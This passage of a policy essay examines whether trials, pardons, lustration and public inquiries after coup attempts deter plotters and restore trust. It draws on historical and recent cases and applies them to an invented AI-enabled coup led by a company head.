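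Over the longer term, countries that held more trials had less torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Guilty verdicts were more strongly associated with lower levels of abuse than trials alone, as deterrence theory would predict. Amnesties were not associated with less abuse, but countries that used them had greater freedom of speech, assembly and other civil and political rights. Countries that combined trials with amnesties saw no further reduction in abuse, and if anything did slightly worse, which counts against the earlier argument that the two reinforce each other.

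The newest results come from a larger database, the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools project, which covers more than 190 countries from 1970 to 2020. In the team's own summary, Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice*, the finding most relevant to a second attempt concerns 99 countries that had been through civil war. Holding ten trials was associated with a roughly 25 per cent lower probability of renewed war after ten years of peace, while amnesties made no apparent difference. The team also found that amnesties did not improve human rights or participation in democracy, which is hard to reconcile with the benefits for civil and political rights in the 2019 study.

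Two other studies from this group of researchers reach different conclusions about whether transitional justice strengthens institutions. *Transitional Justice and the Problem of Democratic Decline* (2025), which covers 118 periods of democracy in 89 countries, links transitional justice to stronger courts and elections. It also suggests that transitional justice may help prevent a complete collapse into autocracy, though not a gradual decline. But in *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future*, López and Dancy (2026) found no significant connection between trials and either judicial independence or fair elections. They ran 24 models to test trials, trials of high-ranking officials, and convictions against eight measures of democracy. Both results could be correct, since the studies use different samples and methods, but a government shouldn't count on trials to strengthen its courts.

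López and Dancy found that countries with more convictions had more pro-democracy demonstrations, but also more movements that wanted to overthrow the political system. Trials and convictions were both associated with greater polarisation, but losing parties were no less willing to accept election results.

Trials like that of the former dictator Efraín Ríos Montt helped to mobilise people on both sides in Guatemala. A court convicted him of genocide in 2013, though a higher court soon overturned the verdict. Within weeks, his sympathisers set up a foundation that began filing criminal complaints against the prosecutors and judges in such cases. Ten years later, prosecutors allied with the foundation tried to stop the president-elect, Bernardo Arévalo, from taking office. The Organization of American States called this an attempted coup. Thousands of people protested, and Arévalo became president.

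Trying the head of an AI company might divide the public less than trying a former president, because company heads seldom have a mass following. But if the defendant had political allies, they could call the trial persecution, especially if the evidence was inside a model that few people could examine.

### Strong governments punish more

Even a complete and accurate record of sentences and later coups could make punishment look effective when it had no effect. Governments that control their armies can punish plotters with less risk, and they are also less likely to face another coup. Governments that fear their armies tend to be lenient, and they remain in danger whatever they do.

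Imagine 100 failed coups, half against strong governments and half against weak ones. The strong governments punish the plotters in 40 of their 50 cases, and the weak ones in 10 of theirs. Suppose that punishment makes no difference, and that strong governments face a second attempt 10 per cent of the time and weak ones 40 per cent. There would be eight further attempts after the 50 cases with punishment and 17 after the 50 without it. A researcher who didn't account for the strength of the government would wrongly conclude that punishment cuts the risk by about half.

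Trials can also appear to help democracies survive simply because longer-lived democracies have more time to hold them. A democracy that collapses after five years has had little chance to hold trials, whereas one that lasts thirty years may have held dozens.

The error can also make punishment look more harmful than it is. People demand trials most strongly where the abuses were worst, so trials may coincide with violence they did not cause. A ruler may also punish plotters most severely when further plots seem likely, which would make it look as if severe punishment caused those plots.

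To reduce these errors, López and Dancy compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of differences between countries that never change, such as geography. Dancy and colleagues did the same, and also weighted their data to compare countries with similar courts, kinds of transition and records of abuse. Neither method fully accounts for a government that punishes more and becomes safer because it is growing stronger.

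### Germany, Spain, Venezuela and Argentina

People who argue about punishing plotters often rely on a few famous cases.

In November 1923, Adolf Hitler and General Erich Ludendorff tried to seize power in Munich and march on Berlin. Police stopped them, and about twenty people died. Sympathetic judges acquitted Ludendorff and gave Hitler the minimum sentence for high treason, five years in prison. They refused to deport him to Austria. He was out of prison before the end of 1924.

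Hitler never attempted another putsch after 1923, though his light sentence is the best-known argument against leniency. He sought power through elections instead, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in 1933. Even if he had served all five years of his sentence, he would have been free before the Depression brought his party millions of votes. A somewhat stricter judge probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, though deportation or a much longer sentence might have. Ludendorff is a better example of someone who went unpunished and tried again. Nobody prosecuted him for his part in the 1920 Kapp putsch in Berlin, and he joined Hitler's putsch three years later.

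Spain also had a repeat offender, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, who planned to kidnap the cabinet in 1978. A military court sentenced him to seven months in prison and let him keep his rank. On 23 February 1981, less than a year after that verdict, he led about 200 armed men into parliament and held its members overnight, while General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal, and the coup collapsed the next day.

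This time the courts were severe, sentencing Tejero and Milans del Bosch to thirty years each. The government appealed against some of the lighter sentences, and in 1983 the Supreme Court raised General Alfonso Armada's from six years to thirty. No one has openly attempted a coup in Spain since. But in October 1982, four months after the first verdicts, the authorities uncovered another plot by army officers, so the long sentences hadn't deterred everyone. Spain also joined NATO that year, elected a government with a large majority, and brought the army under firmer civilian control. Any of these could explain why the attempts stopped, and a weaker government might not have dared to appeal the lighter sentences.

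In Venezuela, Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in February 1992. The government let him go on television to tell his comrades to surrender, and the broadcast made him famous. Other officers attempted another coup that November, while he was in prison. In 1994, President Rafael Caldera had the case against him dropped before any verdict, and four years later Chávez won the presidency. Stokes (2023) uses him as a warning against letting insurrectionists get away with it.

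De Bruin and Sullivan's distinction between two kinds of resources helps explain Chávez's return. Officers who lose their posts lose the troops and weapons they would need for another coup. Politicians rely on public support, which may outlast a prison sentence. Chávez lost his troops and weapons but gained public support. A conviction with a ban on holding office might have kept him off the ballot, but it wouldn't have removed the discontent that made him popular.

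Argentina tried concessions after the Easter mutiny of 1987. Congress protected most officers from trial, but some of the same officers mutinied again in January 1988, and others that December. Dancy notes that observers now see the early unrest more as pressure for an amnesty than as a serious bid for power. In October 1989, President Menem pardoned many of the mutineers, along with officers accused of earlier crimes. Fourteen months later, followers of Colonel Mohamed Alí Seineldín, whom Menem had pardoned, seized army buildings in Buenos Aires and killed fellow soldiers. Loyal troops attacked on Menem's orders and defeated the rebels within a day, and a court sentenced Seineldín to life in prison.

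That was the last mutiny. Supporters of punishment can argue that concessions encouraged three further uprisings, and that only force and a life sentence ended them. Nino's supporters can answer that loyal troops were willing to attack the rebels in 1990 because most officers no longer feared trial. Menem also pardoned the former junta leaders a few weeks after the last revolt, so the army got almost everything it had wanted at the same time as the mutineers went to prison. We can't tell from this case whether the punishment or the pardons kept the peace, but pardoning the mutineers themselves had clearly failed to satisfy Seineldín.

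Seineldín and Tejero both tried again by force when given a second chance, and in both cases the state had left them with followers in uniform. Hitler and Chávez came back through elections, which no penalty for coups can deter. The head of the company in the invented case could have a third route, because skill at training models and the loyalty of a few engineers would survive a prison sentence, much as Chávez's popularity did. The judge should therefore give as much thought to what the head will be allowed to do after release as to the length of the sentence.

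## Whether convictions last: South Korea, Brazil and the United States

A plotter may leave prison long before the sentence ends if a later government grants a pardon or a later legislature changes the law. Three democracies have faced attempts to seize or keep power since 2021. By December 2026, South Korean courts were still adding to former president Yoon Suk Yeol's sentences, Brazil's Congress had shortened the penalties for attempting a coup, and an American president had pardoned nearly everyone convicted over the attack on the Capitol. None of these attempts depended on AI, so any lesson for an AI-enabled coup comes from conventional politics.

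### South Korea

Yoon declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but enough members got past them to vote down the decree, which forced the cabinet to lift it. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, suspending him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from criminal charges except for insurrection and treason, so prosecutors could charge Yoon with insurrection before his removal. In January 2025 he became the country's first sitting president to be arrested and indicted. A court released him in March because of a dispute over how long prosecutors could hold him, and investigators arrested him again in July.

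By then Yoon's rival Lee Jae Myung had won an early presidential election, and the Assembly had created a special counsel, a prosecutor with a separate staff who handles a single matter. Lee chose Cho Eun-suk for the job from names proposed by two parties opposed to Yoon. Yoon's party had no say, so his supporters can complain that his enemies picked his prosecutor. The judges have been less predictable. In October 2026 a Seoul court acquitted two former generals because prosecutors hadn't shown that the generals meant to undermine the constitutional order.

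The most serious case is still open because both sides have appealed. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had illegally sent troops and police to seize the legislature and arrest his opponents, and had meant to rule unchecked for a "considerable time", according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). A ringleader can receive only death or life imprisonment, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Cho wants the death penalty, which would be largely symbolic because South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. Yoon says he was acting within his powers and wanted to warn the public that the opposition was paralysing the government.

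EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that the appeal hearings ended in early November and that the court will rule on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors also want a life sentence for Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and 20 years for the former national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, who told the court he regretted not opposing the orders he was given.

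A smaller case against Yoon ended on 9 July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he denied cabinet members their right to deliberate before the declaration, falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed it, and used the presidential security service to resist arrest. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended an insurrection, so he would still have years to serve if the High Court acquitted him of insurrection in January.

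In another case, the courts found that Yoon had ordered drone flights over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea was sending south. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years in June. On 4 December the High Court cut this to 23, and it also shortened the sentences of Kim and a former counterintelligence chief, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Cho had asked the court to keep the 30 years. Such reductions are ordinary on appeal, and this one probably makes the remaining sentence harder to dismiss as revenge.

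All of these rulings came while Yoon's opponents held the presidency, so it isn't yet clear whether they would survive a change of government. South Korea's history suggests they might not last even if his opponents stay in power. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who took power in 1979 and 1980, received a life sentence that became final in April 1997. President Kim Young-sam pardoned him that December, with the agreement of the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had sentenced to death under Chun. In 2021 President Moon Jae-in pardoned his predecessor Park Geun-hye, who had been imprisoned for corruption. A president can pardon a named person without asking the Assembly, and both presidents pardoned a political opponent in the name of national unity.

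Yoon's old party may also have mixed feelings about him. In November an appeal court upheld a suspended sentence for lies he told during his 2022 campaign. If that conviction becomes final, his election will be retroactively void and the party will have to repay about 39.7 billion won in election expenses, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation* (2026).

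### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Brazil's Supreme Court later found that he and his aides had then tried to persuade the military commanders to support a decree that would have stopped Lula from governing. The heads of the army and air force refused. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters wrecked the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidency.

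Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, supervised the federal police investigation. According to the police, some of the plotters had planned to kill him. He also sat on the panel of five justices that convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Because the case began in the highest court, Bolsonaro could not appeal to a higher one. This made the verdict final sooner than in South Korea, but it also gave his supporters a stronger complaint about fairness.

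They took the complaint to Congress, where opposition members wanted an amnesty. In December 2025 both houses passed a compromise, the *Lei da Dosimetria* (sentencing law), which leaves the convictions in place but reduces the punishment. Lula vetoed the whole bill on 8 January 2026, the third anniversary of the riot. Congress overrode the veto on 30 April, and the law took effect on 8 May. Moraes then suspended it in the cases under the Supreme Court's control until the court could decide whether it was constitutional.

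On 6 December Flávio Dino cast the sixth vote to uphold the law, which made a majority (Pugliesi, 2026, *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro*). The justices are voting online and can change their votes or ask to interrupt the case until 15 December. The majority crosses party lines, since it includes both Dino, who was Lula's justice minister on the day of the riot, and Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro appointed.

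The law changes two calculations, one of which is how judges combine sentences. Brazil treats a coup and the violent abolition of democratic rule as separate crimes, and judges used to add the two sentences together. For crimes committed in the same context, they now take the heavier sentence and increase it by a fraction. If a judge set eight years for the coup and six for the abolition of democratic rule, the total under the old rule would be 14 years. Under the new rule, increasing the heavier sentence by a quarter would give ten.

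The other calculation determines when a prisoner may move from a closed prison to a semi-open regime, which can allow work outside. In certain circumstances, the law lowers the share of the sentence a prisoner must serve first from a quarter to a sixth. For a term of 27 years and three months, that means about four and a half years instead of nearly seven.

Bolsonaro's total sentence may also fall to 20 years, according to O Dia's *STF forma maioria para validar Dosimetria, que beneficia Bolsonaro* (2026), and a sixth of that is three years and four months. His lawyers expect him to qualify in 2028. He has been confined since August 2025, so they seem to be assuming either the shorter sentence or other reductions.

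Bolsonaro may not get the shorter total sentence. *Moraes vota pela validade da Lei da Dosimetria* (Anjos, 2026) reports that Moraes voted to uphold the law but said judges should still add up sentences for crimes committed through separate acts. The judgment against Bolsonaro had found several such acts at different times. Moraes is also expected to rule on any recalculation. For now Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest.

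Supporters of the reduction have a good argument about the followers. One woman, best known for writing on a statue in lipstick during the riot, received 14 years. The law allows sentences to be cut by up to two-thirds for people who committed their crimes as part of a crowd, unless they led or paid for the riot. Dino accepts this as long as judges assess each person's conduct and don't apply the cut to everyone who was there. It also seems reasonable to object to two full sentences for what may have been a single attempt to overthrow a government. *Moraes vota para validar Lei da Dosimetria, que beneficia Jair Bolsonaro* (Gullino, 2026) reports that Moraes defended the right of Congress to revise criminal law and called its choice "legitimate and reasonable".

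The case against the new law is that Bolsonaro's allies used it to rewrite the law he was convicted under. Future plotters may conclude that their sentences can be reduced later. The law also reduces the penalty for the next attempt, since it applies to new crimes as well as old ones. Prado (2026), in *O problema oculto no julgamento da dosimetria*, objects that while the country argues over how many years Bolsonaro will serve, the court is loosening the constitution's rules on how laws are made.

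If coup plotters, like ordinary criminals, care more about the likelihood of punishment than its severity, cutting a sentence from 27 years to 20 does limited harm as long as the conviction stands. But the argument about followers doesn't justify reducing the leader's term, and Congress could have shortened their sentences without shortening his.

An amnesty would go much further. Correio do Povo's *Moraes e Nunes Marques divergem sobre anistia a condenados* reports that Moraes considers even a partial amnesty or pardon unconstitutional for crimes against democracy, and that Nunes Marques disagrees with him about amnesty. In 2023 the court annulled a pardon that Bolsonaro, as president, had given to an allied congressman convicted of threatening the justices.

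Lula won re-election against Bolsonaro's son Flávio in October 2026, but Bolsonaro's sentence still came under attack because his allies could assemble a majority in Congress without holding the presidency. The Straits Times' *Bolsonaro sentence reduction backed by Brazil court* (2026) says Bolsonaro, who is 71, could be a contender in 2030 if the authorities let him run.

### The United States

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election victory. The Justice Department's investigation became the largest in its history. Four years after the attack, the department had arrested at least 1,583 people, and courts had convicted 1,270 of them. *The High-Water Mark of the Jan. 6 Prosecutions* (Parloff, 2025) breaks the convictions down into 1,009 guilty pleas, 221 verdicts at trial, and 40 cases in which defendants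 conceded the facts but not their legal significance. Prosecutors charged 608 people with assaulting or impeding police. The most serious convictions were for seditious conspiracy, against leaders of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys.

The case against Trump moved much more slowly. The House of Representatives impeached him within a week, but the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The attorney general didn't appoint Jack Smith as special counsel until November 2022, and Smith charged Trump in August 2023 with conspiring to overturn the election. Trump pleaded not guilty. In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have broad immunity for their official acts, which delayed the case further. No trial had begun when Trump won the November 2024 election, and Smith dropped the charges because Justice Department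 policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people and commuted the sentences of another 14, according to *Full list of January 6 prisoners released by Trump* (Rahman, 2025). The pardons outnumbered the 1,270 convictions that the Justice Department had reported two weeks earlier, probably because they included people whose cases were still open. Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers, had been sentenced to 18 years and had spent about three in custody.

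A commutation ends the punishment but leaves the conviction standing, so the 14 still had criminal records. Courts have since begun to remove the convictions too. CBS News' *Judge vacates convictions of 4 Proud Boys in Jan. 6 Capitol insurrection* reports that a judge threw out the convictions of four Proud Boys in July 2026. In August Judge Amit Mehta reluctantly dismissed the Oath Keepers case at the administration's request and criticised attempts to rewrite the history of the attack, according to ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department* (2026).

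The White House's web page *January 6* (2026) describes a peaceful protest that ended in tragedy, blames entrapment by a "Deep State", and presents the pardons as restoring justice to patriots. Orentlicher hoped that trials would give a country its most authoritative account of a crime. More than a thousand Americans admitted their guilt in court, but the US government now publishes a different account.

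Pompilio (2026), in *The Jan. 6 Pardons*, found that the authorities had arrested, charged or convicted at least 97 of the people who received clemency, almost one in 16, over other crimes, from trespassing to planning to assassinate officials. Her count starts on the day of the riot, so it includes crimes committed before the pardons, and it has no comparison group. It therefore doesn't show how much crime the clemency caused, although Pompilio concludes that the clemency enabled at least some.

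### Speed, bans and pardons

| | South Korea | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the case against the leader | Ordinary prosecutors, then a special counsel chosen by the new president | Federal police supervised by a Supreme Court justice | A special counsel chosen by the attorney general |
| Time from the attack to charges | Under 2 months | 25 months | Almost 31 months |
| Time from the attack to a first verdict | 14 months | 32 months | No trial |
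| Leader's position in December 2026 | In prison, with the main appeal pending | Under house arrest, with a reduction possible | President |
| Who could undo a conviction | Higher courts, or a president by pardon | Congress by changing the law; the justices dispute whether it could grant an amnesty | For federal crimes, a president acting alone |

American prosecutors took about as long to charge Trump as Brazil took to convict Bolsonaro. South Korea was faster partly because Yoon had announced his decree on live television and the country's constitution let prosecutors charge him while he was still president. The American delay mattered a great deal because Trump was running for the office that controls federal prosecutions.

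A quicker trial might not have saved the American cases, because a New York jury convicted Trump of unrelated crimes in May 2024 and he still won the election. In Brazil, the electoral court's earlier ban would have kept Bolsonaro off the 2026 ballot even without his conviction. Colorado tried to keep Trump off the ballot, but the US Supreme Court stopped it. If the aim is to stop a leader from returning to power and cancelling everyone's sentences, a ban on holding office may matter more than prison. But a ban can't stop a relative or an ally from running, and Bolsonaro's son Flávio might have won.

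The United States is the only one of these countries where the accused leader's side has regained the presidency, so the three cases provide only one test of whether convictions survive a change of power. That isn't enough to estimate how often they do. Hardly enough time has passed for a second attempt, so we also can't judge whether punishment deters one. The cases do show that even a thousand convictions may not last when one official can cancel them, and that a sentence can come under attack before any change of president.

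The head of the company in the invented case has no voters, but could still offer a later government something, such as help in rebuilding the company's best models. So it would be unwise to assume that the head would serve all of a 20-year sentence. Suppose the first election comes two years after the verdict and others follow every four years. Suppose also that each has a one-in-four chance of producing a government that releases the head. Five elections would fall within the sentence, so the head would have only a 24 per cent chance of serving it in full, and would serve a little under 11 years on average.

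Prosecutors could follow South Korea's example and bring a narrow case first, perhaps for deleting logs or lying to officials, while the larger one proceeds. That protects against an acquittal or a slow appeal in the larger case, though a pardon could cover both convictions. Because those convicted could be freed early, the search for hidden copies of the weights needs a deadline before their sentences end. A freed politician has to win back supporters before becoming dangerous again, but a freed company head with a surviving copy could try again immediately. Investigators should aim to find the copies, and the agencies to finish securing their systems, before the first election after the verdict.

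## What brings back public trust

Securing the twelve agencies' systems would make them safer to use, but citizens wouldn't automatically believe it. The government should first make the agencies trustworthy, and then give people ways to see that they are. It shouldn't try to raise trust directly, with reassuring broadcasts and a new name for the tax office, because misplaced trust helped the plotters in the invented case. Officials acted on altered orders for days because they had no habit of checking the models' output.

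Some distrust should remain. David cites the political scientist Russell Hardin's warning that complete trust isn't always good. A citizen who double-checks a tax bill after the attempt may find that the models altered it. The government has succeeded when people trust the agencies it has repaired and remain wary of those it hasn't.

### An experiment with a former informer

*Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012), published in the *American Journal of Sociology*, provides the most direct evidence on whether removing people restores trust. It reports a survey experiment in post-communist countries. According to David's book, polling firms interviewed about 1,000 people in each of the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in May and June 2007. Every respondent heard about a Mr Novak (Nowak in Poland, Kovács in Hungary), an expert in an enterprise who had secretly reported on his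 colleagues under communism and had recently taken a job in a government ministry.

Each person heard the story with one of 16 endings. Novak confessed or denied what he had done, the details of his past came out or stayed private, and he lost his job or kept it. The researchers also varied whether the confession or the publication came first. People then said whether they trusted the ministry and whether they expected it to work efficiently, obey the law and be loyal to democracy. David added up the answers to get a score from 0 to 16.

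The table shows how far each ending raised the average score. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | All three countries | Czech Republic | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak lost his job rather than keeping it | 2.87 | 3.83 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Novak confessed rather than denying it | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.57* |
| Details came out rather than staying private | 0.29* | 0.64* | 0.13* | 0.17* |

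Dismissal had by far the largest effect, even in Hungary, where officials with a secret police past had rarely lost their jobs. But dismissal didn't make people enthusiastic. The ministry's average score was 5.73 when it kept Novak and 8.60, barely above the middle of the scale, when it dismissed him.

The experiment also measured trust in Novak himself. Choi and David found that dismissal and confession raised it, while exposure lowered it. The effect of dismissal seems odd, but perhaps people felt he had been punished for what he did. These results give little reason to favor exposure, since it hurt Novak without clearly helping the ministry.

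These findings are awkward for a government that wants to keep engineers who admit what they noticed. If the results carried over, a confession would raise public trust about a third as much as a dismissal would. The government may still prefer the confession for the sake of the investigation, but it should expect that choice to hurt it in the polls. The order of events may matter too, which is another reason to let engineers come forward before they are exposed. David found that in Poland, where confession had the weakest effect, it worked better when nobody had exposed the official first.

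The experiment tested only a limited form of exposure. People had already heard what Novak did, so exposure revealed only the cover name the secret police had used for him. The experiment compared revealing that embarrassing detail with saying nothing. It doesn't show how people would react to learning for the first time that a ministry employed informers, or that it had hidden this from them.

Novak was also plainly guilty, so the experiment didn't test how people react when a ministry dismisses innocent staff along with the guilty. It recorded people's first reactions to a story, and between 17 and 21 per cent of them gave a wrong answer when asked whether Novak had confessed, been exposed or lost his job. David worried that people who sympathised with the old regime might dislike the dismissals that everyone else welcomed. He adjusted for how harshly each person judged Novak, and dismissal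 still raised trust on average. But that average doesn't show whether both sides reacted in the same way, which a government in a divided country would most want to know.

### Twelve countries over two decades

In *Building Trust and Democracy*, political scientist Cynthia Horne compared twelve countries in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1989 and 2012 to study whether vetting programmes changed what people thought of their governments. Wide-ranging, compulsory programmes had the largest effects. They supported some kinds of trust in political institutions but undermined some kinds of trust between people.

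In her chapter *Trust in Government and Government Effectiveness*, Horne finds that only early lustration was clearly associated with trust in government. Later programmes had weaker effects, if any. She uses Poland's to show how late efforts can get caught up in party politics, but she thinks Poland also shows that a country can carry out lustration effectively early or late. Lustration was linked more directly to government effectiveness than to trust, and more extensive programmes seemed to help more.

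Horne wrote in *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024) that countries with more extensive lustration programmes had generally gained more political trust, but that trust had grown more slowly and reached a lower level than reformers had hoped. Reformers had expected revelations to shame collaborators into leaving public life and to make society face its own part in the old regime. But many collaborators stayed, and voters kept electing some of them. People had informed for various reasons, including to protect their families, and their neighbours reacted with sympathy as well as anger.

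A comparison of twelve countries can't prove that lustration caused any of this. Countries that vetted early often broke with communism more sharply in other ways, and a government that already works well may find it easier to run a vetting programme. The survey experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned which ending people heard, but it measured only one reaction on one day. The two methods have different weaknesses, and the results of both suggest that removing compromised officials tends to raise trust in government, so the finding is fairly credible for post-communist Europe. We can only guess whether it holds after a four-day attempt by six people.

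Horne's result on timing suggests that the government in the invented case should announce its vetting within weeks, before the opposition and the governing party take positions on it. If vetting affects trust partly by making government work better, whether pensions arrive on time may matter as much as who lost their job.

### The Davide Commission

Some governments also hold a public inquiry, and the Philippines set one up while the fighting was still going on. Rebel soldiers launched the largest of several coup attempts against President Aquino on 1 December 1989. On 6 December, three days before the last of them surrendered, her *Administrative Order No. 146* (1989) created a fact-finding commission under Hilario Davide. A month later, Congress replaced it with one that had a firmer legal basis.

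The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 6832* (1990) gave the commission a year to establish what had happened and recommend ways to prevent another attempt. Its five members could summon witnesses, demand documents, punish people who obstructed them, and ask the monetary authorities for access to bank records. They had to hold public hearings unless national security or someone's safety required otherwise, pass evidence of crimes to prosecutors, and publish their final report. The president chose all five members, which made it easy for her critics to object.

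Witnesses had to answer even if they might incriminate themselves. But once a witness had claimed the right against self-incrimination, prosecutors couldn't use the answers against them, except for perjury. The commission could also grant full immunity for vital information, and a witness who later refused to repeat it in court lost that protection. Rules like these would suit the forty staff who noticed something, but they would be risky for the six organisers, because forced testimony can spoil a trial. American courts threw out Oliver North's convictions over the Iran-Contra affair because the televised testimony he gave Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses against him. An inquiry should wait until after their trials to question the organisers.

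The commission heard 198 military and 130 civilian witnesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Military Called Divided, Corrupt and Inept*. One of them, a naval officer imprisoned for his alleged role in the attempt, described kickbacks, overpriced uniforms and hospitals where patients had to bring their own drip equipment. The commission's final report, as summarised in Trillanes's *Preventing Military Interventions* (2004), counted 99 dead, 51 of them civilians, and listed causes that included corruption, promotion through political connections, low pay, and the government's failure to provide basic services. Some of its 40 recommendations were practical, such as civilian leadership of the defence department and tighter security for prisoners whose guards might sympathise with them, but others, such as "love of country as the highest value", didn't specify any action.

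A commission appointed by the president published findings that embarrassed her government, which is some evidence of its independence. But a different commission had to repeat the recommendation about civilian leadership after another mutiny in 2003. Trillanes thinks Davide's commission identified the true causes but proposed remedies that didn't address them. He helped lead the 2003 mutiny, so he had an interest in arguing that the soldiers' grievances remained.

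Nobody appears to have measured whether the commission changed public trust. Miranda (1994) writes in *Political Economy in the Post-Marcos Philippines* that surveys since 1986 had found sufficient public support for the government and its authorities, despite six or seven coup attempts. That support began before the commission existed, so the commission can't have created it.

### The January 6 committee

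Pollsters paid much closer attention to the US House committee that investigated the attack of 6 January 2021 and its causes. The House created the committee that summer. It could compel testimony but couldn't prosecute anyone, so it ended by recommending that the Justice Department charge Trump, whom it held chiefly responsible. Its only two Republican members had already fallen out with their party over Trump. The committee presented its evidence in ten televised hearings between June and December 2022. Much of that evidence came from Republicans who had worked for Trump.

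Opinion hardly moved. Brookings' *Polls show Americans are divided on the significance of January 6* (2023) collects polls from before, during and after the hearings. The share of Americans who thought Trump bore a lot of responsibility was 43 per cent in January 2022, 41 per cent in June and 45 per cent in December. The share who thought he had committed a crime was 46 per cent in June and 47 per cent in December. The share who saw the day as an attack on democracy that the country should never forget rose from 50 to 54 per cent over the year.

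One likely reason is that the people the committee most needed to persuade weren't watching. Brookings' *What are Americans thinking about the January 6 hearings* found that only a third of Americans followed the hearings closely and Democrats made up a strong majority of the live audience.

The hearings may have affected a smaller and more dangerous group, the Americans who thought force would be justified to restore Trump to the presidency. *The Jan 6th Hearings are Reducing the Violent Threat to Democracy* (Pape, 2022), which draws on repeated surveys by Robert Pape's team at the University of Chicago, reports that this group shrank from the equivalent of 21 million adults in April 2022 to 13 million in September. Belief that the election was stolen fell only slightly. Pape thinks the hearings and President Biden's speeches condemning the violence probably made some people reconsider,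 though he says he can't be sure. If he is right, an inquiry can make people less willing to support violence without persuading them that their side lost.

Who delivers the message may matter more than how much evidence there is. In an experiment its designers described for CNN (2022), Republican voters read messages from Republican politicians who accepted the 2020 result. The voters came to think that more of the party's leaders accepted the result, and those who thought so were more likely to accept it themselves. The messages didn't make them like the party any less. But *Null effects of pro-democracy speeches by U.S. republicans* tested real speeches that Arnold Schwarzenegger and Senator Mitch McConnell gave after the attack. Hearing one of them once had no effect on Republican voters' commitment to democracy or their acceptance of election losses. The two experiments asked about somewhat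 different attitudes, which may partly explain the different results. Voters may also take one speech as one man's opinion, but several messages as a sign that the party's position has changed.

None of these polls measured trust in institutions directly. But they suggest that an inquiry needs members whom the losing side respects, and that it should recruit them before the parties settle on opposing accounts of what happened. In the invented case, that means inviting the opposition in the first week to choose half the members.

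### Who trusts what after an attempt

The clearest survey evidence on trust in institutions comes from South Korea. In March 2025, while the Constitutional Court was still deciding whether to remove Yoon, a survey reported by The Diplomat (2025) found that 22 per cent of people had quite a lot or a great deal of trust in the presidency. The figure was 65 per cent among those who approved of Yoon and 16 per cent among those who disapproved. Only 14 per cent of all respondents trusted the National Assembly. Its members had climbed past soldiers three months earlier to vote down martial law, but this evidently hadn't won it broad public trust.

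Trust looked much stronger later that year. *South Korea Restores Trust, Realigns Foreign Relations* (Vigers and Barberis Canonico, 2025) reports Gallup confidence figures that set or equalled record highs: 70 per cent for the military, 60 per cent for the honesty of elections, 43 per cent for the national government and 29 per cent for the courts. Yoon had sent soldiers into parliament and a court had removed him from office, yet the military ranked highest of the four and the courts lowest.

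The recovery was uneven. The Korea Economic Institute's *2025 Year in Review* reports a gap of 50 percentage points between progressives' and conservatives' confidence in the government. If the two camps were equal in size, an average of 43 per cent would mean that 68 per cent of one and 18 per cent of the other had confidence. Progressives had just won the presidency, so part of the record may reflect who was in office. Asia News Network's *South Korea's martial law animosity has outlived decree* (2025) reports that supporters of the two main parties rated each other's party at 14 and 18 points out of 100.

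In Turkey, polls in 2016 recorded a steep fall in trust in the army, long among the country's most trusted institutions, as one would expect after soldiers had bombed parliament. Polls about the government are harder to interpret, because people who have just watched it dismiss 100,000 people may not tell a pollster that they distrust it. In Brazil, around nine in ten people polled soon after the riot of January 2023 disapproved of it. But Brazilians are divided over the institutions that dealt with the riot, and Lula's voters trust the Supreme Court far more than Bolsonaro's do.

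National averages of trust can mislead a government about whether it has repaired anything. When power changes hands, one side's trust rises as the other's falls, and the average may rise even if no institution has improved. Trust among people who voted for the losing side is a better measure, as is trust in bodies that neither party controls.

### Public proof about AI systems

An AI-enabled attempt creates difficulties that none of these countries faced. Nobody appears to have tested how to restore trust after one, so the suggestions below are inferences from the evidence above and from ordinary computer security practice.

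The case against the six would rest on logs, messages and model files. Because people know that AI can produce convincing forgeries, the accused can claim that the government faked this evidence, even when it is genuine. The advantage this gives guilty people is sometimes called the liar's dividend.

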